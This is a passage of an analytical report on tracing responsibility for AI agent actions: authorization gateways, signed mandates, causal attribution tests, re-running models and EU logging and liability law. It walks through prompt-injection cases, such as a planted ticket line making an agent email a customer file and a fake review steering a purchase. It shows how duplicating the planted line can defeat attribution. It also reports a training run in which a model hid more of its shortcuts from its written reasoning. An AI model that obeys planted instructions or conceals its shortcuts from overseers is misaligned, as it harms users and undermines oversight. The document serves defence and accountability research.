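In aiAuthZ, the user's software signs each message with a secret key that the gateway also holds. The signature covers the user's identity, the session, a hash of the message, the time and a number that can be used only once. Every tool call must carry the identifier of the latest verified message in that session. The gateway looks up the user's role and checks the call against the policy, which can restrict file paths, web addresses and recipients.

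AP2 records the limits the user approved but not what the user typed. aiAuthZ stores the user's message, encrypted, and links it to each later call, which is valuable for a record of instructions. But the link shows only that the call came after the message. In the support ticket case, it would tie the harmful email to the employee's request for a summary. Kodathala also concedes that aiAuthZ's signatures cannot prove to a third party who wrote a message, because anyone who can check them can also forge them, as with NabaOS's receipts.

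Kodathala ran 15 models through eight attack scenarios based on real agent incidents, five times each. Among models that completed all eight, the share of scenarios refused in all five runs ranged from 38% to 100%. Claude Opus 4.8, the most expensive, scored 50%. With the gateway, no attack reached a tool, and each decision took at most 0.03 milliseconds. The test made this easier by identifying the attacker as someone other than the agent's owner, since the policy reserved the dangerous tools for owners. The result mainly shows that the outcome no longer depends on the choice of model.

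The banking benchmark, AgentDojo, is a better test of a mandate's limits, because the attacker's text reaches the agent while it is working for the real account holder. The gateway allowed payments only to known payees. It blocked all seven tool calls that served the attacker, but it also blocked a legitimate payment to a new payee. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100% to 80%. The two models had already resisted every attack without a defence, so here the gateway reduced usefulness without lowering the attack success rate. Each condition had only 20 attack cases.

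Kodathala also tested two agent programs that still had their own built-in tools. The models used those tools to perform the sensitive action without ever going through the gateway. He thinks the strongest remedy is to keep all passwords on the gateway, as some of the receipt systems do.

### When a permitted action is the wrong one

A valid signature proves that a text was signed with a particular key, but not that the person holding the key understood the text. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy shoes when the price drops below $100, but the agent drafts a mandate with a limit of $200, and the user approves it after a glance. If the agent then orders at $199, the signed record contradicts the user's true account of what they asked for.

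AP2 requires the agent to repeat back what it thinks it should buy, and the user to approve the mandate on a screen that no language model controls. This helps users who read the screen. However, in the documentation's example of buying a rabbit for $150, the request to the user's wallet contains the screen text and the mandate as separate items. If the two differed, the mandate alone would not show what the user saw.

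Broad mandates are a problem because the agent has to interpret them. One of Mastercard's examples, "Buy me a racket and some balls under $300 from Tennis Warehouse", could cover a child's racket or a professional's. In a separate report, Mastercard calls turning delegated intent into enforceable limits the "decisive challenge". Users can narrow the mandate to a single product number, but then they have to find the product themselves.

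An attacker can exploit the same freedom. In the example of the red and blue shoes, an attacker could plant a product review saying that the blue pair falls apart, which leads the agent to buy the red pair for $199. The purchase is authorised because red is on the user's list, but the instruction that caused it came from the attacker. The mandates and receipts would be identical if the agent had misread the user's preference or if the blue pair had sold out. Distinguishing these cases would require the text the agent read and a test of whether that text influenced its choice.

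The designers mostly accept that a signed mandate cannot prevent misuse within its limits. AP2 is designed on the assumption that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, and it relies on the limits to cap the loss. Racioppi excludes misuse that satisfies every rule from Mandato's scope, and writes that constraints "bound *authority*, not *judgment*". Kodathala says that a verified identity does not stop an injected instruction from using the real user's permissions. Capping the loss works well for a $200 purchase, but less well for a support agent, where a single permitted email can expose a customer's whole file.

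The designers mainly handle consequential steps by going back to a person for approval. In AP2, a merchant that is unsure what the user wanted can require the user to return and approve the exact order. Fourez likewise expects merchants to decide when they need further confirmation. Mandato lets the principal mark a type of call as always requiring confirmation.

In the support ticket case, the company could have required confirmation for every email to an outside address. The employee, who had asked only for a summary, would then have seen a request to send a customer's file to a stranger, and might well have refused. If the employee had approved it out of habit, the log would show a properly authorised email, and the company could blame the employee. That might be unfair, because an employee who could see that the request came from the ticket would be much more likely to recognise the attack.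 Mandato's approval screen displays the call and the clause that requires confirmation, but the description of the screen does not mention the text that prompted the call.

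## Experiments that test which text caused an action

In the support ticket case, a complete, signed record would prove that the planted line was in the agent's context when the agent emailed the customer file. To find out whether the line caused the email, an investigator has to change the context, run the model again, and see whether it still sends the file.

Researchers developed most of these tests, known as causal attribution methods, to stop prompt injections in running agents. In that setting, a test must finish within seconds, before the tool call goes ahead. An investigator working after the fact may have months to run the test, but may lack the model, the exact context or both.

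### Leaving out one passage at a time

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, use leave-one-out attribution, which compares the model's behaviour with and without a single passage:

score = log P(action | full context) − log P(action | context without the passage)

P is the probability that the model gives to the action it took. A score near zero means that the passage made little difference, and a high score means that the action depended on it. Here are the scores for the harmful email, with invented probabilities and natural logarithms:

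| Text removed | Probability of the email | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 | |
| The employee's request for a summary | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| The planted line | 0.01 | 4.38 |

The request hardly affects this step, while the email almost disappears without the planted line.

CausalArmor calculates these scores for the user's request and every tool result before an agent does anything consequential, such as sending a message or changing data. If a tool result scores higher than the request, a second model removes the instructions from that result and the agent chooses its action again.

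Companies that sell access to models generally don't let customers calculate the probability of a given text, so CausalArmor computes the scores on a smaller stand-in, Google's downloadable Gemma 3 12B. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which leave-one-out scores from two models, one ten times the size of the other, had a correlation of 0.94. In their own tests, stand-ins with more than 12 billion parameters caught nearly all attacks. That is good enough for a defence, but in a dispute over a single email, the other side could fairly object that the scores describe Gemma and not the model that sent the email.

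The main tests used 629 attack tasks and three ways of wording the attack, all on AgentDojo, the benchmark Kodathala also used to test aiAuthZ. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro as the agent, between 5.1% and 8.9% of attacks succeeded without a defence, and at most 0.11% with CausalArmor. With CausalArmor, the agent completed 86.6% of ordinary tasks, down from 92.8%, and took 22% longer. PromptArmor, a defence that cleans every tool result, was about as secure, but the agent completed only 77.3% of ordinary tasks and took 78% longer. In a harder benchmark, where the attacker reads the conversation and adapts, CausalArmor cut the attack success rate from 88.9% to 3.7%.

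These figures measure how often the defence stopped an attack, not how often it identified the right passage. Cleaning a harmless passage along with the malicious one still counts as a success.

### Two copies of the planted line

Suppose the attacker puts the same line in the ticket and in an attachment, which the agent opens with a separate tool call. If the investigator removes only one copy, the probability of the email falls only from 0.80 to 0.78, because the other copy can still cause it. Leave-one-out therefore gives each copy a score of log 0.80 − log 0.78, or about 0.03. Removing both would cut the probability to 0.01, but leave-one-out removes just one copy at a time.

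If the employee's request still scores 0.11, it now scores higher than either copy. CausalArmor in its default setting would allow the email to be sent, and an investigator who relied on the scores might blame the employee. Two copies inside the same ticket would not cause this problem, because CausalArmor removes each tool result as a whole.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could spread influence over several passages. They argue that this is hard in ordinary language, because even an attack prepared over several steps usually needs one decisive sentence to trigger the action. Their argument is plausible for an instruction split into pieces, but it does not apply to one repeated in full across passages. Kim and colleagues suggest that future work test groups of passages together.

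Researchers studying models that answer questions from long documents already knew of this weakness. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about a television series' release date. One passage states the date and another orders the model to output that same date, so removing either one changes little. The paper also describes the opposite failure, which occurs if a researcher tests each passage on its own. A model can conclude that Alice is taller than Charlie from "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Charlie", but neither sentence is enough by itself.

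Shapley values, a method for dividing credit among contributors, deal with both problems. The researcher adds the passages one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each contributes. In the ticket example, whichever copy comes first raises the probability from 0.01 to 0.78, a gain of 4.36 in log probability, and the other adds 0.03. Each copy therefore gets an average of 2.19. But the number of combinations doubles with every extra passage, and 20 passages have more than a million. TracLLM saved time by scoring groups of passages, discarding the low-scoring groups and splitting the rest. In one test it found 89% of the texts that an attacker had planted.

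### Rewriting everything the agent read

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, change all the outside text at once. Their system checks each tool call before it runs:

1. The agent proposes a call from its normal context.
2. A language model rewrites the tool results so that they read less like orders. It turns structured data into plain sentences and commands into reports, so that an order to send a document becomes a remark that the text asks for this.
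3. The agent chooses again. It has the rewritten text, but the same user request and the same earlier actions, so that the second attempt cannot drift away from the first for unrelated reasons.
4. If the second attempt contains the same call with the same arguments, the original call runs. If the tool is the same but the arguments differ, another model judges whether the original call still fits the user's task. If the tool is missing, AttriGuard blocks the call.

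In the ticket case, the rewritten ticket would report that somebody wants a customer file sent to an outside address. An agent that only has to summarise the ticket would probably mention this and send nothing, so AttriGuard would block the email. A second copy of the line in an attachment would not help the attacker, because the system rewrites both. However, the result shows only that the email depended on commands somewhere in the outside text, not which passage contained them.

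He and colleagues tested four models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B) on 882 AgentDojo attack cases, and compared AttriGuard with 13 other defences. None of the fixed attacks succeeded against AttriGuard. With Gemini, it raised the average time per task from 11.5 to 32.4 seconds. CaMeL, a system that plans the whole task before it sees any outside text, also stopped every attack, but it took 165 seconds and the agent completed only 38% of ordinary tasks, compared with 67% under AttriGuard. In a further test, an automated attacker studied the defence and made up to 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. It succeeded in 6.6% of cases with Gemini and 9.8% with Llama, compared with 29.5% and 24.6% against the best rival defences.

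The outcome depends on how heavily the system rewrites the text. One type of attack succeeded against GPT-4.1-mini 12.2% of the time when the researchers only flattened structured data into sentences, and never when they also turned commands into reports. Two experts who chose different levels of rewriting could therefore disagree about whether the outside text caused a particular call.

The researchers also left out cases where the user tells the agent to follow outside text, for example by asking it to complete the to-do list in a file that an attacker can edit. An item on that list may well cause the action, but the agent would still be doing what the user asked.

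### Finding the step and then the sentence

In a long transcript, testing every sentence is expensive. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, first look for the decisive step and then search only within it. They rebuild the transcript one item at a time, where an item is a user message, a memory, a tool result or something the agent wrote. After each item, they calculate how probable the final action has become:

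gain of item i = log P(action | items 1 to i) − log P(action | items 1 to i−1)

The items with the largest gains go on to the second stage, where each sentence gets two scores. The "drop" is the leave-one-out score. The "hold" is the log-probability of the action given that sentence alone, minus the action's log-probability given the full text so far. Adding the two scores favours sentences that are both necessary and sufficient for the action.

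The hold helps when an attacker repeats a line within one ticket. Each copy has a drop of only 0.03. But if one copy alone gives the email a probability of 0.60, its hold is log 0.60 − log 0.80, or −0.29. An irrelevant sentence that alone gives a probability of 0.001 has a hold of −6.68. Both copies therefore have a much higher hold than the rest of the ticket.

The first stage handles copies in separate items less well, since it gives most of the credit to whichever arrived first. For the ticket and its attachment, the three ways of scoring give very different results:

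| Method | Copy in the ticket, read first | Copy in the attachment, read second |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Gain in order of arrival | 4.36 | 0.03 |
| Shapley value | 2.19 | 2.19 |

If different people planted the two copies, the choice of method could decide which of them appears responsible.

Qian and colleagues tried their method on only eight transcripts, which they designed and generated with Llama 3.1 70B. In one, a planted email makes an assistant leak an address. In another, an assistant set up to be frugal recommends a $1,000 chair after the user reports that an expensive laptop had paid for itself. Five people marked the sentences they thought responsible, and the researchers kept those that all five chose. The sentence the method ranked highest was among them in 93.75% of cases. Leave-one-out and ContextCite, which removes random sets of sentences and fits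 a simple model to the results, each scored 81.25%. These percentages fit 15 and 13 hits out of 16, so the difference may come from two cases. The main text doesn't report how much compute the method needs.

### Accuracy on longer tasks

A much larger test, in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026), gave worse results. Chen, Sun and colleagues collected 1,351 agent transcripts and labelled the one earlier item in each that was most responsible for a chosen action. Leave-one-out ranked that item first in 53.7% of cases, and measuring each item's gain in order of arrival did so in 36.9%.

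Both methods did much better when the labelled cause came immediately before the action:

| Type of action | Leave-one-out, cause just before | Leave-one-out, cause further back | Order of arrival, cause just before | Order of arrival, cause further back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task | 100% | 12.0% | 100% | 46.9% |
| Unsafe action | 85.2% | 36.8% | 41.3% | 30.1% |
| Refusal | 94.6% | 44.6% | 18.0% | 12.7% |

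The two perfect scores mean little because only the system message and the user's instruction came before the action in those 117 cases, which left almost no other text to choose from. The most relevant figure for a disputed action is 36.8%, because a planted line often causes harm several steps after the agent reads it. Duplication may explain part of the drop, since removing an instruction leaves a copy behind if the agent has already repeated it in its reasoning or in a plan.

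The labels may also be unreliable. A language model helped write them. Chen and colleagues say that people reviewed them, but the only checks they describe used fixed rules and a second language model, and they do not describe re-running the original agents to confirm a label. A score of 53.7% therefore measures agreement with an informed opinion about the cause, and some apparent errors may be errors in the labels.

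An action can also have several causes, and which one is relevant depends on what the investigator wants to know. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, give the example of an airline agent that cancels a booking. The airline's policy and the customer's confirmation explain why it cancelled, and the customer's request supplied the booking number. In the ticket case, "why did the agent send a file?" and "why this customer's file?" could likewise have different answers.

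The researchers wrote 1,396 such questions about recorded agent actions, covering which policy an action rested on, where a value came from, how a failure spread and what led to unsafe behaviour. They answer the questions using three small downloadable models with two to three billion parameters. With each model, they estimate how sensitive the choice between the actual action and an alternative is to each earlier piece of text, giving extra weight to text that resembles the question. If all three models rank the same step first, that step is the answer; otherwise, another model picks from their top candidates.

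On 1,041 questions about agents running on GPT-4.1, this system found the labelled source 64.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best among the large commercial models that were given the whole transcript and the question, at 60.4%. Leave-one-out on the same small models scored between 32% and 45%. The system took 7.4 seconds per question on one graphics processor, and the commercial models took between 10.5 and 36.9 seconds.

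At that accuracy, more than a third of the answers are wrong, so the system is better suited to choosing which passages to test than to settling a dispute. It also does not measure what caused the acting model's action. In a separate test on downloadable agents, some of the small models ranked the labelled source higher than the acting model did, which suggests that the labels follow what a careful reader would consider relevant. Liu and colleagues say that their results describe evidence in the visible record and do not establish how the acting model worked internally or assign responsibility.

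A faster approach is to examine the model's attention weights, which measure how strongly it links each word of its output to each earlier word. *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses these weights, taken from a single pass through the model, to pick out a few passages for a second model to inspect. This is a good way to find passages that may have caused an action, but it doesn't test whether the action would have changed without them, because it removes no text.

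### What a re-run requires

All of these experiments start from the exact context. OpenClaw, for example, does not keep a copy, so an examiner would have to reconstruct it, and any mistake could change the result. If the reconstruction leaves out a rule against emailing strangers, the agent may be more likely to send the file than it was originally.

The investigator also needs the same version of the model. Developers update and retire models, and a newer version may not follow a planted line that the old one followed. The outside researchers could not run any such test on the main model in the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had deactivated it.

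The re-run must not repeat the damage either. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that saves the agent's state each time a tool returns a result. The defence then restores that state and re-runs the agent up to its next action, keeping the tools and model settings the same and varying only the user's request and the outside text. It never carries out the tool calls the agent proposes in these tests. An investigator could use the same procedure if the operator had saved the state. Testing several steps in a row is harder, because the agent might call a tool that it did not call the first time, and the record would contain no result for that call.

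Even with all this in place, two runs may differ, because a model normally picks each token at random, weighted by probability. Setting a value called the temperature to zero makes the model always pick the most probable token, but the investigator is then testing the agent under different conditions from those of the original run.

Some variation remains at temperature zero. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and a busy server may change the order. If two tokens are almost equally probable, that difference can determine which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may change. In experiments by He and colleagues, runs occasionally differed even with the temperature set to zero and fixed random seeds, the numbers that start the random choices. They think the main reason is that providers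 send requests to differently configured machines. Variation also led AttriGuard to block legitimate calls on long travel-booking tasks, where Llama's tool calls often differed between the original run and the re-run even without an attack.

A single re-run therefore proves little. If the agent sends the file in 80 of 100 runs with the planted line and in 1 of 100 without it, the line clearly has an effect. But if it sends the file in 80 of 100 runs with the employee's request and in 72 of 100 without it, the difference could easily be chance. An investigator would need about 440 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size at the usual 5% significance level. Anyone with the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) can often avoid these repeated runs by calculating the probabilities directly.

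### Checking that the stated model wrote the output

An operator could also edit a harmful tool call, or blame it on a model that didn't produce it. If the record lacks a signature from the model's developer, an investigator with the weights can still check whether the output is consistent with the stated model.

The investigator gives the model the logged context, followed by the logged output one token at a time. At each position, the model calculates how probable the next token was. Most tokens will be probable if this model wrote the text, and usually fewer will be if a different model or a person wrote it. The check is much stronger if the server saved the random seed, because the investigator can then repeat the same random choices and should get the same tokens, apart from a few mismatches due to rounding.

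A good match shows that the output is consistent with the stated model, context and settings. A match over a few hundred tokens can be strong evidence against a swapped model or a rewritten context. A match on a short tool call is much weaker evidence, because many models would write the same command to email a given file to a given address. A match also doesn't show when the model produced the output, whether the operator ran the model ten times and logged only one result, or whether the software carried out the call.

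For most commercial models, only the developer has the weights, so the check depends on a company that may be a party to the dispute. An outsider can send the same prompts to the public service and compare the answers statistically, but that tests the current service, which may have changed since the incident. A server with a trusted execution environment, the protected processor described earlier for the flight recorder, could prove which model it has loaded as it runs, but only if the provider set this up before the incident.

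### The model's own explanation

A model that has followed a planted instruction can also produce a convincing justification for it. For this reason, He and colleagues chose not to base their defence on asking an agent why it acted or reading the reasoning text it wrote at the time, though these are the easiest ways to find out. In a 2025 study, Wang and colleagues tested a related method, where a model cites the passages that support its answer, and found that a planted instruction could make it cite the wrong ones.

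Reasoning text written before the action is better evidence than an explanation written afterwards, but training can make it less reliable. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (13 October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

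A reasoning text that includes "the ticket tells me to send the file" gives the investigator a specific claim to test, but one that never mentions the ticket is only weak evidence that the ticket played no part. Even at the lower of Google's two figures, about one shortcut in nine went unmentioned. To rely on a missing mention, an investigator would need to know how the developer trained that version of the model, and operators rarely have that information.

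An agent's own reasoning text can also cause an action, because the agent reads it again at the next step. Kim and colleagues showed this with an agent that had to read and follow a landlord's notice. The notice contained a planted claim that the file was only a preview and that the agent must make a payment to see the rest. Their system removed the planted text, but the agent had already written that it needed to pay, and it still sent the money. When the system also blanked out the reasoning written after the planted text, the agent returned to its real task of updating the rent. Across all their tests, 1.75% of attacks succeeded when the reasoning stayed in place and 0.29% when the system removed it.

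The context of the final tool call may therefore not contain the original instruction. A leave-one-out test on that context would point to the agent's own reasoning. To find the planted text, an investigator has to repeat the test on the earlier step where the agent wrote that reasoning. This is another reason to store the text, although the dispute over privacy and trade secrets shows that not everyone will agree to it.

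### Judging from outside

A person who receives an agent's email or reads its post sees neither the agent's context nor its reasoning. *Behind the Prompt* conjectures that nobody can tell from a post alone whether a person privately directed it. Knowing when the post appeared and in which community does not settle the question, because an owner could have specified both in the same private instruction.

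The study covered 370,737 posts by 46,872 agents on Moltbook. Agents grouped by signs such as a verified email address behaved differently on average, but those differences do not show who was behind a particular post. A search for text patterns found apparent private details, such as passwords, locations or the operator's identity, in 26.8% of posts. Such a detail may suggest that a person gave the agent instructions, but its absence does not prove that nobody did.

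The conjecture mainly rules out certainty, since one of two possible explanations can still be more likely than the other. If an agent praises its owner's product at nine every morning, most people would reasonably suspect the owner, and a civil court may only need to decide which explanation is more probable. Outsiders can still be badly mistaken, however. Hugging Face could see only the agents' actions, and it inferred a different main motive from the one the outside researchers later found in the transcripts.

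Disclosing the agent's instructions would not always help. The argument also covers owners who direct an agent by training it further. An instruction trained into the model does not appear in the context, so leave-one-out has no passage to remove and would not detect it.

### Causes in the model and causes in law

Courts in many countries first ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act, a test that resembles leave-one-out. *Causal Detection of Multi-Step LLM Agent Attacks* describes a detector, CausalTrace, that applies almost the same test. It uses a map of how the agent's steps depend on one another to work out whether the harmful outcome would have occurred if something had blocked the injection. This needs little computing, but errors in the map can make the answer wrong.

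The score measures a text's influence on one step, with everything else left in place, while the legal test can cover the whole sequence of events. In the ticket example, the employee's request scores only 0.11 because the ticket is already in the agent's context when the agent is about to send the email. But without the request, the agent would not have opened the ticket, and no file would have left the company.

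A high score does not imply fault. If the investigator removes the definition of the email tool, the agent cannot send the email, so the definition scores higher than the planted line. Yet the definition is harmless, and thousands of legitimate tasks also depend on it. Legal fault depends on whether the operator should have given that tool to an agent that reads messages from strangers.

Duplicates also cause trouble in law. If two people independently plant the same line, each can say that the agent would have sent the file anyway. Many legal systems make an exception when either act alone would have been enough, so that both wrongdoers don't escape liability. An expert witness should report what happened when both lines were missing as well as the two leave-one-out scores of 0.03, because those scores alone would mislead the court.

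If sound tests show that this version of the model sent the file in 80% of runs with the planted line and 1% without it, that is strong evidence that the line caused the email. To hold the ticket's author liable, a court would still need proof of who wrote the line and what that person intended. The operator might argue that a stranger's deliberate attack breaks the link between its own carelessness and the loss. That argument is weaker if the operator should have expected such attacks, but re-running the model cannot show what the operator knew.

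## European rules on logs and missing evidence

The EU's AI Act will require some companies to keep logs of their AI systems, and a new EU directive on defective products lets courts presume a defect when a defendant withholds evidence. Neither law helps the customer in the support ticket case much.

### Logging duties in the AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, has detailed rules for systems it classes as high-risk. The main rule on logs, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, requires these systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people recognise when a system may present a risk or has changed substantially, monitor it after it goes on sale, and monitor its operation in use.

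Article 12 lists specific log contents only for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who checked the result. For other high-risk systems, the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) largely chooses which events to log. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's draft compliance guide, treats a similar list as the minimum for every high-risk system, which goes further than the article.

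Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, the Act's word for operators. Each company has to keep only the logs under its control, so an operator whose agent runs on somebody else's servers may have little to keep. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can set a different period.

Article 12 does not mention instruction provenance or tamper evidence. A provider could probably comply with a log that an administrator can edit and that attributes text planted by a stranger to the user. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use or output, but that does not stop an operator from editing its own log. Sharif's draft log format has stricter requirements for high-risk systems, but they are not part of the Act.

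Some interpret Article 12 as requiring more than it explicitly states. aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, interprets the duty to recognise risks as a reason to log the inputs that cause unwanted behaviour. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough where people and AI work together, because many failures come from confusion over who was supposed to do or check what. Both interpretations are reasonable, and the second would bring the law closer to requiring a record of who instructed whom. But no court has yet applied the article, and a provider that logs less can argue that its wording requires no more.

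### Agents outside the high-risk rules

Under the Act, whether an agent is high-risk depends mainly on its intended use, not on how much damage it could do. Annex III lists high-risk uses in areas such as hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Annex I covers AI in products already subject to safety laws, such as medical devices and machinery. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk, but one that reads support tickets would not, even if it can open every customer's file and email anyone. Coding agents, shopping agents and personal assistants such as OpenClaw also fall outside the Act's high-risk rules in their ordinary uses.

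A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, makes it harder to classify general-purpose agents as high-risk through Annex I. One way a system can qualify is as a "safety component" of a product. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) states that a system does not have a safety function if its provider intends it only for purposes such as user assistance, automation or convenience.

The amendment also postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems. The National Law Review reports that it entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before the rules for Annex III would have applied. Article 12 now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those in Annex I. Some AI components of the EU's own large databases have until the end of 2030 to comply, according to *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. As of December 2026, no company yet has to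 keep a log under Article 12.

The EU said the delay was mainly because the technical standards and the national bodies meant to supervise the rules were late. The standards could specify what Article 12 leaves open. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes how two of them fit together. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI logging, supplies the technical content, and a European standard, prEN 18229-1, connects it to the Act. Once the EU has formally recognised a European standard, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching articles.

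Neither standard was final in June 2026. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* lists ISO/IEC 24970 as a final draft, the last stage before publication. iTeh's catalogue entry *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gives June 2027 as the planned date for the European edition, and iTeh's *prEN 18229-1* gives the end of May 2027 for the other standard. If these dates hold, providers will have about six months to adapt their logs before the first deadline. According to its published summary, ISO/IEC 24970 will provide common requirements and an information model for logging events, but the summary does not mention the source of instructions.

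### Reporting serious incidents

Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the authorities in the country where it happened, as soon as the provider has established that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

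The report is due at the latest 15 days after the company becomes aware of the incident, or 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. That rule should prevent a provider from quietly replacing the model before anyone can run it again, but it covers only the system and does not mention the log.

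The deadline also depends on when somebody notices the problem. Anthropic's false murder tip went unnoticed in a log for 72 days, and under a rule like this one, the countdown would have started only when staff found it.

The support agent is not high-risk, so its developer has no duty to report the leaked customer file under Article 73. If the agent were high-risk, the leak might count as a reportable breach of fundamental rights. Article 55 of the Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to document and report serious incidents, whatever the model is used for. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, the support company must notify its data protection authority within 72 hours of learning about the leak, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also document the facts, which is hard to do well without a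 log.

### Withheld evidence and defective products

The AI Act does not give an injured person a right to compensation. The most relevant new law on compensation is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces the product liability rules of 1985. It makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective products, whether or not they were careless, and it expressly covers software.

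The directive covers products that a company first sells or puts into use after 8 December 2026. The original text said 9 December, and many summaries still do, but the EU corrected it in May 2026. An agent first sold or put into use by that corrected date stays under the 1985 rules, which do not mention software or require anyone to disclose evidence. The directive also exempts free, open-source software that nobody develops or supplies as part of a business. This exemption might protect the volunteers behind a project like OpenClaw, but not a company that sells a product built on it.

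The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must pass by 9 December 2026. If a country is late, a customer generally cannot invoke the directive itself against a private company, but judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible.

#### Disclosure and presumptions

A person claiming compensation has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. With an AI agent, the defendant holds most of the evidence of the defect and of causation. The directive therefore lets the claimant ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it has. The claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, and disclosure is limited to what is necessary and proportionate.

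Judges can also order a party to present the evidence in an accessible and understandable form, which could matter a lot when the evidence is a transcript of several million tokens. They can restrict who sees the material to protect trade secrets, which partly answers the developers' objection to keeping reasoning text.

If the defendant fails to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective. A separate presumption, that the defect caused the damage, applies if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect.

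A further rule helps claimants who still face excessive difficulties in proving their case after disclosure, particularly because of technical complexity. If the claimant shows that a defect, a causal link or both are likely, the court must presume what the claimant could not fully prove. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions with its own evidence. A well-protected log would be good evidence for this, so honest manufacturers have a reason to keep one.

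### The ticket case with and without a log

The directive does not cover most of the losses in the support ticket case. It compensates only natural persons, and only for death or injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. The agent sent a copy of the customer's file to a stranger but left the original intact, so the leak by itself is not compensable damage. The support company cannot recover its lost business or the cost of its investigation, and neither can a customer that is a company. The directive also excludes property used exclusively for work and data used for work.

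Suppose the file contained a private customer's medical history, the stranger published it, and the customer developed depression, which a doctor diagnosed. The directive covers medically recognised psychological harm. The customer sues the agent developer, which sold the agent in 2027.

#### With a full log

Suppose the developer hosts the agent and hands over a complete log, which shows that the software put the ticket's text into the context without marking it as untrusted and that nothing checked the email before it was sent. The customer's lawyer can argue that the product did not provide the safety people are entitled to expect. A court must consider reasonably foreseeable use, and a ticket agent is meant to read messages from strangers. Re-running the model could show whether the planted line caused the email.

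The log might also help the developer. If it shows that the support company had switched off a confirmation step for outside emails, the developer can argue that the product was safe as supplied. But if the court still finds the product defective, then under the directive the developer cannot reduce what it owes the injured person by blaming a third party, such as the ticket's author or the support company. This largely removes the argument that a stranger's deliberate attack should excuse the manufacturer of an unsafe agent. The developer can only try to recover some of the money from others afterwards, under national law.

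#### With the log missing

If there is no log in court, the result depends on why:

| What happened to the log | Position of the customer |
|---|---|
| The developer has it and does not disclose it | The court presumes that the agent was defective |
| The developer deleted it before the dispute | Unclear, because the duty covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal |
| The developer's software never wrote one | Also unclear, for the same reason |
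| Only the support company has it | No presumption against the developer |

The second and third rows show a weakness in the directive. On a literal reading, a developer with no log has not failed to disclose evidence, because it has none to disclose. A court might be unwilling to let the developer benefit from having no log, especially if it deleted the log after learning of the leak, but the directive does not settle the question. The customer would probably rely on the rule about excessive difficulties, but would still have to show that a defect was likely, perhaps with the mail service's delivery record and tests of the same version of the agent.

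If the agent had been high-risk, the customer could also try another presumption, which applies when a product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the risk of that damage. An agent with no logging function would breach Article 12. The developer could answer that logs help people find a danger but do not prevent a leak. The customer cannot use this presumption against a support agent, because the missing log breaches neither Article 12 nor Article 19.

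The situation in the last row may be the most common, since operators hold many of the fields an investigator needs. The support company is normally not a defendant under the directive unless it built the agent or modified it so heavily that the law treats it as the manufacturer. If the company is not part of the case, the customer would need to use a procedure in national law to get the log, and these procedures differ between countries.

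The customer may do better to sue the support company under the GDPR, which allows compensation for non-material harm and so might not require a diagnosis. A company that broke the GDPR escapes liability only if it proves that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage. Without a log, the support company would find that hard to prove. The product liability directive does not affect these rights.

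Under the directive, an injured person has three years to sue, starting when they knew or should have known of the damage, the defect and the identity of the company responsible. The right normally ends ten years after the product went on sale. The AI Act's minimum retention period for logs is six months, and most agents have no minimum. A developer could therefore lawfully delete every relevant entry years before the customer finds out what happened.

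### Erasure and permanent records

Keeping all logs for ten years would solve that problem but conflict with the GDPR. The regulation lets companies collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, and requires them to delete it when that purpose ends and, in many cases, when the person asks. An exact record of an agent's context is hard to reconcile with these rules because it may contain a customer's whole file when the agent needed only the phone number. Software that saves the full context at every step may store that file a hundred times.

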